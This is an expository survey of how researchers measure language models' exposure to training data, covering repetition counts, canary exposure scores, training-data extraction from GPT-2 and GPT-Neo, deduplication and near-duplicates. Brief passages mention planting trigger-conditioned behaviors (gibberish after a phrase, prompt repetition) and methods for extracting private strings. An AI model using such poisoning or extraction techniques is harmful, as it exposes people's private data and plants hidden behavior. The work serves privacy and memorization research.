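# Units of exposure for measuring how training data shapes language model behavior

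## What counts as exposure to training data

Exposure to training data is a language model's contact with particular material during training, such as a sentence, a fact about a person, or examples of a way of answering. People need a unit of exposure to say how much is too much when a chatbot might give out private addresses, or how much is enough when a model should learn some chemistry. Researchers mostly use four units. They count the documents that contain the material, measure its share of all the text, count how often the same text repeats, or estimate from the training calculations how much one example changed the model. The same data can be a large amount in one of these units and a negligible amount in another.

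### Tokens, steps and passes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its training corpus is a collection of documents, such as web pages, books and code files, which the training software joins and cuts into sequences of equal length. The model processes these sequences in batches. After each batch, the software computes a gradient, a list of how the prediction error would change if each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) changed slightly. The software then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This adjustment is called a gradient step, or update.

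In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a family of open models to study memorization. Each batch held 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. The runs on 100 billion tokens took 48,000 updates, and the runs on 500 billion took 238,500. A 200-token text makes up roughly one ten-thousandth of the tokens in an update that includes it.

The usual measure of prediction error is the loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave the token that came next. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 if the model gave that token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Averaging over the text gives a loss in nats per token. Some papers use bits per byte instead, which makes it easier to compare models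 that split text into tokens differently. If a token averages four bytes, 1 nat per token is about 0.36 bits per byte.

One trip through the corpus is a pass, or epoch. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, more specialized set, such as instructions paired with good answers. The same number of tokens is therefore a much larger share of the data in fine-tuning than in pretraining. For example, 12,000 tokens are 0.000012% of a pretraining corpus of 100 billion tokens, but 0.12% of a fine-tuning set of 10 million.

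There is a well-known rule of thumb for the size of a pretraining corpus. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 44 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the loss to

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, $E$ the loss that would remain however large both became, and the other letters fitted constants. The cost of training grows roughly with $N$ times $D$, so a fixed budget forces a trade between the two. The best trade came out at about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, the model that gave the rule its name, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts behind the rule were ambiguous by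 up to 15.2%. They refitted the law under three readings of those counts and got about 20 each time. The runs were all single-pass, according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), so the rule does not cover repeated text.

Developers now train on far more tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal ratio. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter among models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, excluding those that use only some of their parameters for each token.

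The ratio of training tokens to parameters affects what share of the training data a given document makes up. A model with a billion parameters would train on 20 billion tokens under the rule and on about a trillion at the recent median, which cuts any one document's share by a factor of 52. At a fixed ratio, a model ten times the size trains on ten times as much text. Its exposure to a given set of documents is the same if the number of documents is what matters, but a tenth as large if their share of the text is.

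### Four units and one example

*Repetition count* is the number of times a model trains on the same text, counting both copies in the corpus and repeated passes over it. A text with 16 copies in the corpus has a repetition count of 64 after four passes, the same as a text with 64 copies after one pass.

*Document count* is the number of distinct training documents that contain or express the thing of interest. Identical copies count once. If 64 websites post the same press release unchanged, its document count is 1. If 64 journalists each write their own article about an event, the event's document count is 64. If 64 otherwise different articles quote the same sentence, both counts for that sentence are 64.

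*Token share* is the number of tokens devoted to the thing, divided by all the tokens in training. Repeats go into both numbers.

*Gradient influence* is an estimate, from gradients, of how much a training example changed a given output of the model.

Take a made-up biography of 200 tokens, and let the copies overwrite other text so that the total stays round.

| What the model trains on | Repetition count | Document count | Tokens about the person | Token share |
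|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 copies, one pass over 100 billion tokens | 64 | 1 | 12,800 | 0.0000128% |
| 64 copies, one pass over 500 billion tokens | 64 | 1 | 12,800 | 0.00000256% |
| 320 copies, one pass over 500 billion tokens | 320 | 1 | 64,000 | 0.0000128% |
| 16 copies, four passes over 25 billion tokens | 64 | 1 | 12,800 | 0.0000128% |
| 64 paraphrases, one pass over 100 billion tokens | 1 each | 64 | about 12,800 | about 0.0000128% |

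Consider a text copied 64 times in each of two corpora, one five times the size of the other. Its repetition count is the same in both, but its share of tokens in the larger corpus is a fifth of its share in the smaller one. Replacing the copies with 64 different paraphrases, each appearing once, keeps the token share almost the same. It also lowers the repetition count from 64 to 1 and raises the number of distinct versions from 1 to 64.

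The table has no column for gradient influence because researchers can't calculate it from the corpus alone. They can calculate repetition count, document count and token share before training starts, but gradient influence requires a trained model and a particular output. For example, the biography may have a large influence on the model's answer about where the person was born and none on its answers about chess.

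Gradient influence approximates the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in a model's output after retraining without one example. The leave-one-out effect is easier to define than gradient influence but takes far more compute to measure. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, call this effect self-influence when the output is the model's prediction of that same example, and they use self-influence as the formal definition of memorization. They also note that leave-one-out effects are insensitive to duplicates. Deleting one of 64 identical copies leaves 63, so the effect of each copy can be close to zero even if the 64 together, a large exposure by repetition count, are the only reason the model knows the text.

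The word "exposure" also has a narrower technical meaning. Some researchers plant artificial strings, known as canaries, in training data and use "exposure" for a score of how strongly the model memorized a canary, based on the canary's rank among alternatives. This score measures an outcome of training, not how much contact the model had with the string. In the canary literature, "exposure rose with repetition" therefore reports a finding about memorization, while in the ordinary sense of exposure it is close to a tautology.

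### What the unit has to predict

Training on a text can have at least three kinds of effects, and there is no obvious reason why one unit of exposure should predict them all.

After training on a text, a model may recite it word for word when given the opening, or at least assign it a lower loss than it would have without that training. It may instead use a fact from the text to correctly answer a question that the text never put in that form. Or it may show a behavior, such as refusing certain requests or agreeing too readily with the user, across many prompts that resemble no single training text. Some behaviors are trigger-conditioned, meaning they appear only when the prompt contains a particular cue. For example, a model may write normally until a certain phrase appears, then produce gibberish.

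The Hubble models could recite some of their training text without being able to answer questions about it. Wei and colleagues planted synthetic biographies that each end in a random identifier. The models could complete the identifier when the prompt contained the whole biography up to that point, but not when it contained only the person's name, even though the planted text and the number of copies were the same in both cases. Wei and colleagues also planted chat logs by speakers whose assigned personas never appeared in the data. The models memorized the logs but did little better than chance at picking the right persona for a username.

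More copies can improve performance on one task and hurt it on a closely related one. WinoGrande is a benchmark in which the model must work out which noun a sentence refers to. When Wei and colleagues planted its items in training data as multiple-choice questions and tested them as fill-in-the-blank sentences, accuracy could fall as the number of copies rose.

Even for one kind of outcome, such as memorization, the number of repetitions required depends on the measure. The larger Hubble model already had a significantly lower loss on Wikipedia passages planted four times in the 100-billion-token corpus, but word-for-word continuation showed no difference until 16 copies.

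Hubble covers recited text and facts, and it contains no planted trigger. Its results should not be applied to behaviors without separate evidence, because behaviors come from a different sort of data. Five hundred different examples of a habit each have a repetition count of 1, so document count describes them much better than repetition count does. Experiments on data mixing add a further complication, because most of them measure loss on held-out text, meaning new text from the same source. This is closer to measuring a general skill than recitation, and repetition that improves recitation can make the loss worse.

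### Holding one unit fixed

A unit of exposure is adequate for an outcome if the outcome stays the same when that unit is held fixed and the others vary. Suppose that 64 copies in 100 billion tokens and 64 copies in 500 billion leave two otherwise similar models equally able to recite the biography. Repetition count has then passed one test. If the larger corpus needs 320 copies to get the same result, token share has passed instead. A single clean failure rules a unit out for that outcome, but a pass covers only the range tested.

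Natural corpora rarely show which unit of exposure drives recall, because the units increase together. A famous person appears in more documents than an obscure one, and also has more tokens and more verbatim copies of the same encyclopedia entry. Recall would correlate with all of these even if only one of them caused it. Texts that recur often may also differ in kind from other texts. Wei and colleagues give the example of a memorized sentence in an ordinary corpus, where it is hard to tell whether the model memorized it because it is simple or because it came up often.

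To address this, they randomly assigned texts to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with a coarser scale for the smaller sets, so that each level would include both easy and hard texts. They also removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the planted texts, so that the assigned counts would match the actual number of copies. The counts were still misleading for a small test set called ELLie. Many of its items share their first sentence, and the random assignment put these items at different levels, so items with an official count of zero had near-duplicates in the corpus. Models trained on the planted data got more than half of those zero-count items right, while models trained without it got almost none right, and the set was useless for comparing corpus sizes.

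Planting does not free the units from each other completely, since arithmetic ties them. If a text of $\ell$ tokens has repetition count $r$ in a run of $D$ tokens, its token share is

$$s = \frac{r\,\ell}{D}$$

and nobody can change $s$ with $r$ and $\ell$ fixed except by changing the length of the run. In Hubble, 64 copies come up on average once every 750 updates in the shorter run and once every 3,700 or so in the longer one. Wei and colleagues found weaker memorization in the longer run at the same number of copies, on nearly all tasks. So repetition count by itself is not adequate for reciting. But the longer run had a smaller token share, wider gaps between copies and more updates on other text, all at once, and the comparison cannot say which of these was responsible.

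Experiments that mix a small specialized source into general text have the same problem. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) kept the total number of tokens fixed for each model size. Unique specialized text equaled a fraction $\alpha$ of the total and was repeated $e$ times, and web text filled the rest. The specialized share is therefore $e\alpha$, so changing the number of repetitions also changes the share. With $\alpha$ at one tenth, going from one repetition to seven raises the specialized share from 10% to 70% and cuts the web text from 90% to 30%. The paper also varied $\alpha$ from one fortieth to one tenth. The number of repetitions that gave the lowest loss hardly changed, but the loss itself fell as $\alpha$ rose. Repetition count is therefore nearly adequate for predicting the best setting, but not for predicting how well the model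 will perform at that setting.

Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, held the share fixed instead. Their specialized pool of 100 million tokens always supplied 80% of training, so each extra repetition also added 25 million tokens of general text. On a mathematical and scientific corpus, a 520-million-parameter model's held-out loss was 0.524 nats higher after sixteen repetitions than after eight. The share was the same in both runs, so share is not an adequate measure of exposure for held-out loss. The result doesn't show that repetition count is adequate either, because the general text and the length of training also doubled. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) holds both constant by fixing the token total and keeping the repeated material at about a tenth of it while the number of replays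 varies. However, more replays still mean a smaller pool of distinct documents.

A related choice is whether the material of interest comes on top of the other data or takes its place. For one biography this makes no practical difference. For anything larger it does, and Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, show how much by comparing each repeated run with two baselines. A model that makes $R$ passes over $U$ unique tokens trains on $D = RU$ tokens. Set against a single pass over the same $U$ tokens, the repeats are an addition, and their average value is

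$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}$$

where $U_{\text{eq}}$ is the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss in one pass. Set against a single pass over $D$ fresh tokens, the repeats are a replacement, and the extra loss is their cost. Say a model makes four passes over a billion tokens and ends up as good as one that saw 3.4 billion fresh tokens once. Then $\eta$ is 0.8. The repeats were worth 2.4 billion fresh tokens, and they still fell short of the 3 billion they displaced. "Repetition helped" and "repetition hurt" are both true of that one run.

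Chai and Xiong found that a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Over eight passes at 5 tokens per parameter, the average value dropped to zero or below. Whether larger models tolerate less repetition also depends on what a study holds fixed, so a claim that they do needs to name that quantity. When every model had a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from 15.3 at 127 million parameters to 3.6 at 2 billion. When the unique data grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed around four on web text. Li and colleagues fixed the total tokens per parameter and saw the best repetition count rise slightly with model size.

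Training runs can match on repetition count, document count and token share and still differ in held-out loss. Chai and Xiong trained on the same tokens the same number of times in different orders. Reshuffling blocks of text within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte. Replaying each block several times in a row, instead of returning to it once per pass, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, which is well over 1 nat per token at four bytes a token. Strictly, none of the three units is adequate for held-out loss, so in practice a unit has to be judged by how much of the outcome it leaves unexplained.

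Gradient influence needs a different version of the test because researchers cannot set it in advance, as they can the number of copies. The closest substitute is a counterfactual run, which is identical to another training run except for the data under study. If the influence estimate is accurate, leaving out high-scoring examples should change the model's output, and leaving out low-scoring examples should not.

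## Repetition count and planted test strings

A canary experiment tests how many repetitions a model needs before it memorizes a string it could not have guessed. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) sets out the method. The experimenter chooses a format with blanks, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, and fills the blanks at random to make the canary. The experimenter then adds the canary to the training data a chosen number of times, trains the model as usual, and compares the probability the model assigns to the canary with the probabilities it assigns to other ways of filling the blanks.

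The comparison is needed because a raw probability reflects both memorization and good guessing. A decent English model gives "Mary had a little lamb" a high probability whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Random digits have no pattern to learn, so a model can't predict them better than chance without memorizing them. Usynin and colleagues make the same point about random labels.

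### The canary exposure score

Suppose someone lists all the possible strings in order, starting with the one the model finds most likely. If there are $|R|$ possible strings and the planted one has rank $k$ on the list, its canary exposure score is

$$\log_2 |R| - \log_2 k$$

A nine-digit code has a billion possible values, and $\log_2 10^9$ is about 29.9, so a canary at rank 1 scores about 29.9 and one at rank 1,000 scores about 19.9. A string the model had never trained on would fall, on average, in the middle of the list, where the score is 1. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker working down the list would need.

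The highest possible score depends on the format, so scores from different formats are not comparable. A score of 13.3 is the highest possible for a four-digit code, but for a nine-digit code it means that about 100,000 other strings rank at least as high.

Ranking a billion strings is slow, so Carlini and colleagues usually scored a sample and fitted a smooth curve to estimate how many of the rest would rank above the canary. Canary scores estimated this way can exceed the ceiling. With about $2^{30}$ possible strings, their search algorithm never recovered a canary with an estimated score below 31 and always recovered one with a score above 33.

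A canary can rank first and still be an unlikely output. In one run, the planted number, 281265017, ranked above every other nine-digit number, but the model gave it a probability of only about 1 in 25,000. The model gave 0 a higher probability than 2 as the first digit, so a user who took the most likely digit at each step would have gone wrong at the first one.

The number of planted copies predicted the score poorly across models. A small network trained on 5 megabytes of financial news fully memorized a nine-digit canary planted once, but it made several passes over the text, so the repetition count was higher than one. When the network trained on a tenth of the text, the score was 3 after the first pass and 8 after the third. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries up to 10,000 times in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, and the score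 reached only 10.

The share of the data does not explain this gap either. Ten thousand copies in Smart Compose's billion training sequences is 1 in 100,000, and a 30-character sentence in 5 million characters is about as rare. The two models differed in size, vocabulary and number of passes over the data, any of which could be responsible. Training settings can matter too, since of two word-level models with nearly the same accuracy, one memorized a canary well enough for extraction after nine occurrences, while the other memorized it much less.

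### Repetition in natural text

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tested whether the same thing happens with text that nobody planted. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, they looked for natural canaries in the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found a web page that listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them many times. Each link contained a random six-character ID. The researchers prompted the model with the beginning of a link, sampled 10,000 continuations, and checked whether any of them completed the link correctly.

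The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced every link that appeared 33 times or more and none of the three reported links that appeared 17 times or fewer. The medium-sized model produced about half of the links, and the smallest produced none. When Carlini and colleagues supplied the random ID and used a more thorough search, the smallest model completed one link, which appeared 359 times.

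The link memorized after 33 insertions had a repetition count of roughly 400, not 33, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 for about 12 passes over its data. Its document count was 1, because all the copies were on the same page. Carlini and colleagues graded memorization by the number of distinct documents containing a string, and on that scale this link is as extreme a case as a string that the model trained on once.

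Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how extraction varies with the number of times a sequence appears in the training data. They used GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 6 billion parameters, and its training corpus, the Pile. They selected 1,000 sequences at each of many duplication levels, from 2 to 900 copies. They prompted the model with all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence and counted it as extractable only if the model reproduced all 50 when choosing the most likely token at each step.

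The extractable fraction rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 20 added about as much as going from 100 to 200. GPT-2, which had not trained on the Pile, served as a control. It completed about 6% of the test sequences, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's completions came from memorization rather than good guessing. Longer prompts also raised the fraction. The largest model completed 33% of sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

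Other model families followed this pattern less closely. T5, a Google model that fills in missing words, perfectly solved only 3.5% of sequences with 100 copies, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size on its own task. T5 was also more likely to memorize sequences with 138 to 158 copies than those with 159 to 196. The first group was mostly blank space, which is easy to predict. A 66-billion-parameter OPT model, from a family trained on an overlapping but deduplicated corpus, reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model.

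So the logarithmic curve is not a general law of repetition. It was also measured on text that people repeated for their own reasons, such as software licenses, and the blank-space result is an example of how this can distort a curve. Assigning repetition counts at random, as in Hubble, avoids this problem.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found a much steeper curve with a different measure. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, they counted how often each 100-character sequence from the training data appeared in text that models generated freely. A sequence with ten copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. The rate grew roughly with the cube of the number of copies, so doubling the copies would multiply it by about eight. Doubling the number of passes over the data multiplied the rate by only about three, at every level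 of duplication.

This is a problem for repetition count, which treats an extra copy of a text and an extra pass over the corpus as the same thing. One difference is that extra copies increase the text's share of the corpus, while extra passes repeat everything else as well. But the figure for copies comes from natural duplicates, so part of the measured difference may come from the kinds of text that people copy.

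If repetition drives memorization, removing duplicates should reduce it. Kandpal and colleagues studied web corpora that had already had duplicate documents removed but still contained millions of 400-character passages with ten or more copies. A model trained on a version without repeated passages emitted about one-twentieth as much training text as a model trained on the original.

Carlini and colleagues tested the same kind of deduplication by prompting the model instead of letting it write freely, and found a smaller benefit. For sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, the memorization rate fell from 3.6% to 1.2%. For sequences with more than about 100 copies, deduplication did not help. They suspected that slightly different copies had escaped the filter.

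### Dose, placement and the other canaries

These early studies focused on how memorization grows with the number of copies. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, OpenAI researchers Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) held that number fixed, varied other factors, and found differences in memorization as large as those caused by repetition.

In their fine-tuning experiments, the model learns to rewrite rough emails in one task and to classify questions from bank customers in another. Each canary adds a made-up name and a random four-digit code to an ordinary example. The model has to produce the code in its answer, but in the basic version the code is blacked out in the input, so the model can only learn to associate the code with the rest of the message. With 10,000 possible codes, the highest possible score is 13.29.

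Repetition raised the score. In the banking task with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the median canary score rose from 0.98 with no canaries in training to 3.95 after four appearances, 8.90 after eight and the maximum after sixteen. The number of appearances needed for a high score depended on the model and the task. In a financial question-answering task, the score for Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, was only 2.46 after sixteen appearances but reached the maximum after 32.

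Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the length of training fixed by having each canary appearance replace an ordinary example, so a higher dose also meant fewer ordinary examples. In a third task, which used screenshots, 36 canaries with 128 appearances each filled 4,608 of the 10,000 training rows, or 46%. In the email task, 64 canaries with 512 appearances each filled 32,768 of 66,176 rows, nearly half. Compared with a low-dose model, a model trained at that dose has trained more on the canaries and also much less on ordinary emails.

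The second difference seems to matter. In a version of the email task where the input gave the codes in binary, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-1.7B could copy new codes written in ordinary digits. It copied 224 of 256 after training with 64 appearances per canary, but only 22 after training with 512. Each dose was run only once, but the drop is large. The mixture changes much less at low doses. Sixteen appearances of 64 canaries make up about 1.5% of the email rows, though 10% of the smaller banking set.

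The timing of the appearances also had a large effect, and its direction depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Here are the median scores in the banking task for canaries that appeared eight times, all within one fifth of training.

| Learning rate | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Gradually reduced | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

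With a constant learning rate, canaries shown late in training scored highest, probably because the model had less time to forget them. With a falling rate, the last updates were so small that eight late appearances had almost no effect. The two schedules also differed in their peak and total learning rates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the decline. Still, canaries repeated eight times scored anywhere from near baseline to the maximum.

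Other canaries in the training data also affected the result. In the financial task, canaries that appeared four times had a median score of 1.07 when all the others also appeared four times, and 13.29 when some of the others appeared 16, 64 or 256 times. The mixture changed here too, because the second kind of run contained 2,720 canary examples and the first contained 128.

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran a cleaner test on emails. They kept every training example the same and moved only a group of extra canaries, placing it either shortly before or shortly after the canaries under study. When the extra canaries came first, scores rose for 86% of the canaries under study, with a median increase of 4.77. The mechanism is unclear. A single run counts against the most obvious explanation, that the model had learned what a canary looks like. In that run, the extra canaries were 512 different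 ones that appeared once each, instead of 64 that appeared eight times each, and the median score fell slightly below its level with no extra canaries.

Whether the input contained the code had the largest effect. Qwen3-14B was trained on each canary 512 times with the code visible in the input, and it learned to copy the code perfectly. When the code was then hidden, the median score was 0.87, no better than chance. With the code blacked out during training, 32 appearances were enough to reach the maximum score. A plausible reason is that a model that can copy the code already predicts it almost perfectly, so the loss on the code is close to zero and produces almost no gradient.

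Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Secret Sharer* that a canary's exact format made little difference to the results. That finding now needs an exception for formats that let the model work out the secret from the rest of the text. Binary codes and other disguises mostly gave scores between those for visible and hidden codes, although the order varied between models at high doses.

### Smooth loss and sudden recitation

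The shape of a dose curve also depends on what the experimenter measures. In the screenshot task, Schwarzschild and colleagues recorded both the rank of each code among 20,000 alternatives and whether the model reproduced it exactly. After one or two appearances, none of the four models reproduced any code, although some codes already ranked first. After eight, between 28% and 99.5% of codes ranked first, depending on the model, but the models reproduced only 0% to 64% of them. After 32, every code ranked first and the models reproduced at least 96%. In Hubble, too, the loss changed at a lower dose than word-for-word recitation did.

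Arithmetic explains much of this. When a model writes by sampling from its own probabilities, its chance of producing a particular text of $n$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of all $n$ tokens. If the average loss is $L$ nats per token, that chance is

$$P = e^{-nL}$$

Suppose the loss on a text is 2 nats per token after one copy and falls in inverse proportion to the number of copies.

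| Copies | Loss (nats per token) | Chance of reciting 10 tokens | Chance of reciting 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 500 million | effectively zero |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.7% | 1 in 70 billion |
| 16 | 0.125 | 29% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 0.031 | 73% | 21% |
| 256 | 0.008 | 92% | 68% |

The loss falls without a threshold, and most of the fall comes before the fourth copy. At that point the model can practically never recite 50 tokens, and such recitation becomes common only between 16 and 64 copies. Recitation of 10 tokens becomes common earlier. If the model always picks the most likely token instead of sampling, it either succeeds or fails on each text, and one badly predicted token is enough for failure.

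Researchers have described the effect of repetition as logarithmic, as steeper than linear, and, in a pair of OLMo 2 training runs covered in the section on retention, as linear. They measured different things over different ranges, which may explain why their descriptions differ.

The rate that Kandpal and colleagues measured is a product of many probabilities, so small improvements in each one compound. In the table, going from 16 copies to 64 raises the chance of reproducing 50 tokens about a hundredfold. This increase is much steeper than linear, even though the loss is flattening out.

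Carlini and colleagues counted the fraction of texts that the model could recite. Some texts are easier to memorize than others, so each has its own threshold, the number of copies the model needs before it can recite the text. Suppose the thresholds run from 2 to 2,000 copies and are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling of copies then takes another 10% of the texts past their thresholds, so the fraction rises with the logarithm of the count. Such a curve would mostly reflect how much the texts vary in difficulty and would provide little evidence about how a model learns any one of them.

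A linear result is the easiest to reconcile with the others, because a short enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight. The same effect can be nearly linear from 1 copy to 5 and logarithmic from 2 to 900. None of these studies measured all three outcomes on the same randomly assigned texts, so the reconciliation remains an inference.

### Several experiments in one training run

Researchers can cheaply repeat a fine-tuning experiment with different doses, but most can't afford a separate pretraining run for each dose. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) put ten experiments into a single pretraining run. They retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OLMo 2, a fully open model family, on 210 billion tokens. They replaced 3.7 billion of those tokens (1.8%) with data for the experiments. They used the original model as the comparison because it had trained on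 the same data in the same order, apart from the replacements.

The experiments planted different material and measured different outcomes. One planted canaries, another planted answers to benchmark questions, and a third planted a trigger that made the model repeat its prompt. In a fourth, software checked every 1,000 updates what probability the model assigned to certain invented facts, then adjusted how often they would appear in the next stretch of training. The number of exposures was therefore a result of the experiment, whereas the usual design sets it in advance.

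Experiments can share a training run only if they do not interfere with each other. To check this, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained OLMo model and trained it a little further on the material from one experiment at a time, measuring the outcomes of all the experiments each time. They first tried the method on benchmarks they expected to interact, and found that training on the answers to one science test raised accuracy on a harder version of it by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant interactions among their own experiments, though the method did not suit the one on verbatim memorization. The experiments also barely changed general performance. Accuracy on 10,000 held-out benchmark questions was 55.15% with the experiments and 55.51% without.

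This is compatible with the strong effects between canaries in fine-tuning because the two studies tested different things. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked whether canaries affected other experiments, such as the benchmark experiment, but not whether canaries affected each other. They also warn that experiments aimed at similar behaviors may interact. A shared run is therefore a good way to study different kinds of material, but planting similar canaries at many doses in one run is a poor way to get a clean dose curve.

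The shared run also allows a direct comparison of dose curves for different outcomes, because the model and surrounding data are the same. A canary made of rare tokens had only twice the measured privacy risk when it appeared 16 times as when it appeared once. For benchmark questions, four repetitions of the answers raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19. Increasing the dose 36 times therefore produced about 19 times the effect, which is closer to linear than to logarithmic.

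### From random strings to meaningful text

An experimenter who plants a random string knows what the model would do without it. No other document contains the string, and the chance of guessing it is known exactly, so if the model produces it, the planted copies are the reason. Canaries are therefore good for comparing training methods and for showing that memorization is possible at a given dose.

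Naturally occurring secrets can behave the same way. Carlini and colleagues trained small models on the emails of individual Enron employees, which contained real credit card and social security numbers. They recovered three of the ten numbers they tested.

The number of repetitions a canary needs does not apply to ordinary sentences. Nine random digits contain 29.9 bits of information that the model can't get anywhere else. In an ordinary sentence, grammar and general knowledge supply much of the content, so fewer repetitions may be enough. GPT-2's 6% success rate on the Pile shows that some sentences need none. Carlini and colleagues also found sequences that occurred thousands of times but that a 6-billion-parameter model failed to reproduce exactly, often because of a few unimportant characters.

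Some artificial strings are easier to memorize than others. In the run by Bordt and Pawelczyk, canaries made of rare tokens were the easiest, followed by model-written text and then random tokens. An auditor testing the worst case would choose rare-token canaries, but most private records don't look like them. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that their results do not directly calibrate the risk for real records, and that facts about a person may behave differently from codes.

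One reason is that a canary has only one correct wording, so its repetition count includes every time the model saw it in training. A fact can appear in hundreds of sentences that each occur once, so a model may have plenty of evidence for it even if no sentence repeats. Exact counts can fail even for recitation. In one of the ten experiments in the shared run, the model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although none had appeared verbatim in its training data.

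## Near-copies, paraphrases and what counts as a repeat

A repetition count depends on a rule for deciding when two texts are the same. The rule matters a great deal for ordinary text, because websites reprint an article under a new headline, fix its typos, quote half of it or translate it, and the rule determines which of these versions count as repeats. It hardly matters for planted canaries, because the experimenter inserts identical copies into a corpus that contains nothing similar.

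### Exact counts are a floor

The strictest rule counts only identical sequences of tokens. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, applied it to sentences from novels using infini-gram, a public index of open training corpora. The index is a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, so all the positions where a given sentence begins are next to each other. A search finds the first and last of these positions, and the count is the number of entries from the first through the last.

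Nik Khah calls this count a floor, because the true number of copies can be higher but not lower. A sentence reprinted with curly quotation marks, or with a line break in a different place, is a different sequence of tokens, so the index misses it. The index also doesn't cover the separate mix of text on which the OLMo 2 models finish pretraining.

A count of zero needs care, since an index that is offline also returns nothing. Nik Khah began each batch of queries with a sentence that was certain to be in the corpora, "It is a truth universally acknowledged", and rejected the batch's results if that sentence had a count of zero. An invented sentence may also turn out to exist. When Nik Khah changed a word or two in each of twelve famous lines, two of the altered lines were variants that people had written.

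The count also depends on the length of the passage. Nik Khah extended twelve passages from six novels from 6 words to 40, one word at a time. Most passages kept the same count throughout. In a few, the count fell by a factor of ten at some point after 25 words, where the copies began to differ in formatting. In one, it fell to zero by the tenth word. A 140-word paragraph typically had a count of zero, although the corpora contain many copies of these books. The same novel can therefore have a repetition count of 100 if the unit is a sentence and 0 if it is a paragraph.

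At the levels of repetition common in ordinary text, exact counts barely predicted loss. Nik Khah measured the loss on 747 sentences in two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose training corpora contain each sentence a different number of times. Among sentences from the same book, the family that had trained on more copies tended to have a slightly lower loss. The rank correlation was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. If the index misses many near-duplicates of one sentence and few of another, the exact count is a noisy measure of the real dose, which may partly explain the weak correlation.

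Looser rules count more texts as repeats. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) discusses two such rules. OpenAI used a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta used a shared run of eight tokens for Llama 3. These checks take little compute but are easy to defeat, since changing every eighth token of a text leaves no shared run of eight. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) instead counts a text as part of the training data if some training sequence of the same length is within a chosen distance of it, such as a certain number of edits. All of these rules treat a near-duplicate as either a repeat or not, though its effect on the model could be anywhere between that of an exact repeat and none.

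### How much a near-duplicate is worth

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured the effect of near-duplicates in units of exact copies. They generated 200 canaries, each 100 tokens of ordinary-looking text. For each canary in a randomly chosen half, they inserted one exact copy and nine altered versions into a book, then trained an existing model for one pass over 100 such books. They measured memorization by how well the model's token probabilities separated the inserted canaries from the ones they had left out.

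To convert the result into copies, they repeated the training with one to ten exact copies of each canary and looked for the number that gave the same separation. Suppose one exact copy and nine near-duplicates give the same separation as 6.85 exact copies. The nine near-duplicates then have the same effect as 5.85 exact copies, so each counts as 0.65 of a copy.

These are some of the values for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters.

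| Change to the 100-token canary | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
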